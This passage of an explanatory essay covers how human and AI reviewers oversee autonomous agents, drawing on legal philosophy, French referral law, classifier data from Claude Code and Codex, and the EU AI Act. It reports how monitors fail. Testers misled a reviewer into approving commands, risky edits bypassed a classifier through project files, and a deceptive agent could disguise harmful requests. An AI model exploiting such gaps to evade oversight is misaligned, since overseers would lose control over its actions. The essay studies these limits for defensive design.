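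A second opinion from other models may help an overseer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, half saw ChatGPT's average accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each suggestion, based on scores from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A company could show the overseer whether other models object to a deletion, though this would help less if all the models missed the same problem.

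### Whether the overseer has an answer

An attentive overseer with plenty of time may still not know whether the trained network is a customer record. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained why in "Verifiability" (1945). Suppose a creature looks and behaves like a cat, but later grows gigantic or comes back to life. Nobody has decided whether to call it a cat, because nobody has had a reason to. Waismann called this feature of ordinary concepts *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "pink" more precise by specifying a range of shades, but no definition anticipates every possibility.

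The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers ordinary cars, but it may be unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and never considered how much quiet they would give up for children's enjoyment. Whoever settles the case has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the rule more definite.

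If Hart is right, an overseer who says "keep the network" may be making a new decision about what "customer record" means rather than reporting what it always meant. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, argued against Hart that the principles behind the law usually give a right answer even in hard cases. A rule's purpose does settle some of them. If the company keeps records only to prove what customers ordered, a network that reproduces their messages with errors is of little use. But if the company wants both to preserve what customers wrote and to protect their privacy, those aims conflict, and somebody has to choose whether to keep the network or delete it.

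Methods such as KWIK learning assume that there is a true rule to discover. If there is no settled rule about networks, two overseers can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Asking many employees then measures what they would prefer, and averaging their answers doesn't bring the agent closer to a true rule.

Who answers also matters. The storage manager may know exactly what is on the disk but lack the authority to redefine a company rule. The agent should send a question about redefining the rule to someone who has that authority, say that no earlier case settles it, and record the answer and its reasons as a decision that people can later revise.

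### When French judges had to ask the legislature

France once set up a system, later known as the *référé législatif*, for referring such decisions to the people who made the rules. Before the Revolution, its high courts had issued general rulings that worked like laws. In August 1790, the National Assembly barred courts from doing this and told them to consult the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one.

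A judge could refer a question to the legislature when a law was unclear or didn't cover a case. A second law, from November 1790, made referral compulsory when lower courts kept disagreeing with the Tribunal de cassation, which could annul their judgments. If the tribunal had annulled two judgments in a case and a third court ruled the same way as the first two, the legislature had to declare what the law meant before the tribunal could consider the question again.

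Portalis's *Discours préliminaire du premier projet de Code civil* (1801), which introduced the draft Civil Code, rejects the idea that judges should wait for lawmakers. Portalis considered interpreting a law to decide a case an essential part of a judge's work, but he thought judges should not settle questions by general rulings. When a law was obscure, they should study it more deeply, and when there was no law, they should turn to custom or fairness. He also argued that legislators who intervened in a live dispute could be misled as easily as courts, and that a judge's errors were less dangerous because a higher court could correct them.

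France promulgated the Civil Code on 21 March 1804, as Department of Justice Canada's *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code* notes. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide a case because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Compulsory referral survived in altered forms until 1837, when a new law made the highest court's second ruling in a case binding on the point of law.

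A judge who doesn't decide leaves somebody without a remedy, while the server agent can often leave a file alone without much harm. A higher court can also overturn a judgment, but nobody can restore a permanently deleted network. The French experience therefore supports letting agents decide unclear cases when people can reverse the result, but gives much less support to letting them guess about irreversible actions.

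France later brought back a limited form of referral, this time to higher courts. A 1987 law let administrative courts ask for an opinion on a legal question if it was new, seriously difficult and relevant to many disputes, according to a French Sénat report on a bill to give ordinary courts a similar option. An agent could use the same three tests to decide which questions deserve a senior person's time, but it would also need to consider the size of the possible harm. For example, it should ask what to do with the only surviving copy of a customer's messages, even though the question may never come up again.

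### Grouping questions and reusing answers

A company can reduce an overseer's load by removing duplicate questions. In Ancker and colleagues' study, 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug warnings repeated one they had already received about the same patient that year.

The agent can also group questions that raise the same doubt. If the 1,000 daily questions fall into 40 kinds and each kind takes half an hour of careful thought, answering them takes 20 hours instead of 83. A general permission to delete can cover an item whose deletion would do serious harm, so the agent should show the overseer the most unusual items in each group. Waiting to collect a group also adds to the delay.

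People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

Past answers can become standing rules, as long as the agent doesn't read too much into them. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had wrongly allowed. In most cases, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change didn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once.

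A standing rule should therefore record which action the overseer allowed, for what kind of item, and why. If the answer was a new decision about an unsettled concept, the company could also give the rule an expiry date. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with the classifier. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow any program to run but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

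### AI reviewers and human reviewers

In auto mode, Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing those within the project. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first is fast and cautious, and on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second reasons about each flagged action, which reduced that rate to 0.4%. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and involve a human.

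Codex has a similar system, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A separate AI agent reviews each request to leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three. For the 200 agents in the example, this would reduce 7,200 daily questions to 30, and one human reviewer could spend 16 minutes on each.

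The human then depends on the AI reviewer to notice which cases are hard, because nobody sees the requests it approves. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so adding the second stage reduced interruptions but let more dangerous actions through. Developers accept tradeoffs like this because people bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms, as OpenAI found with its automated code reviewer.

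A classifier that catches clear dangers may still miss ambiguous ones. In an independent test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, auto mode had a false-negative rate of 81% across 128 ambiguous scenarios, and many risky changes bypassed its classifier because the agent made them by editing project files. If this result holds up, the classifier is least reliable in ambiguous cases, where agents most need an overseer.

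Real use gives some evidence that AI review is better than routine manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses AI review. But users chose their mode, and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

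Adding a human behind the AI reviewer helps only if the human catches what the AI misses. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the classifier missed 116, and the testers caught six of them (about 5%). They caught nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. The human check would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer with 16 minutes per case might do much better if they saw only cases that an AI had flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test this.

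Human reviewers get tired, whereas the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the same AI reviewer may check requests from thousands of agents, so one blind spot can affect all of them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands. They also say it can't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or act only inside the sandbox.

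A company could also divide the human work. AI reviewers would settle routine requests, trained staff would handle unclear facts, and a small group with authority over the rule would decide whether it should cover something new. Evidence for such arrangements is still limited. Hospitals have tried sorting warnings by urgency and suppressing the least useful ones, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of this work, found support only from single-site studies.

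### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The high-risk category includes certain systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, but it usually wouldn't include an agent that maintains a company's servers.

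The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Under Article 14, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

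These duties address several of the problems above, especially the need for authority when an answer amounts to a new decision. But Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may review and no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness alone may not help much, since the 44 physicians, despite their training, made more mistakes when the advice was flawed.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.
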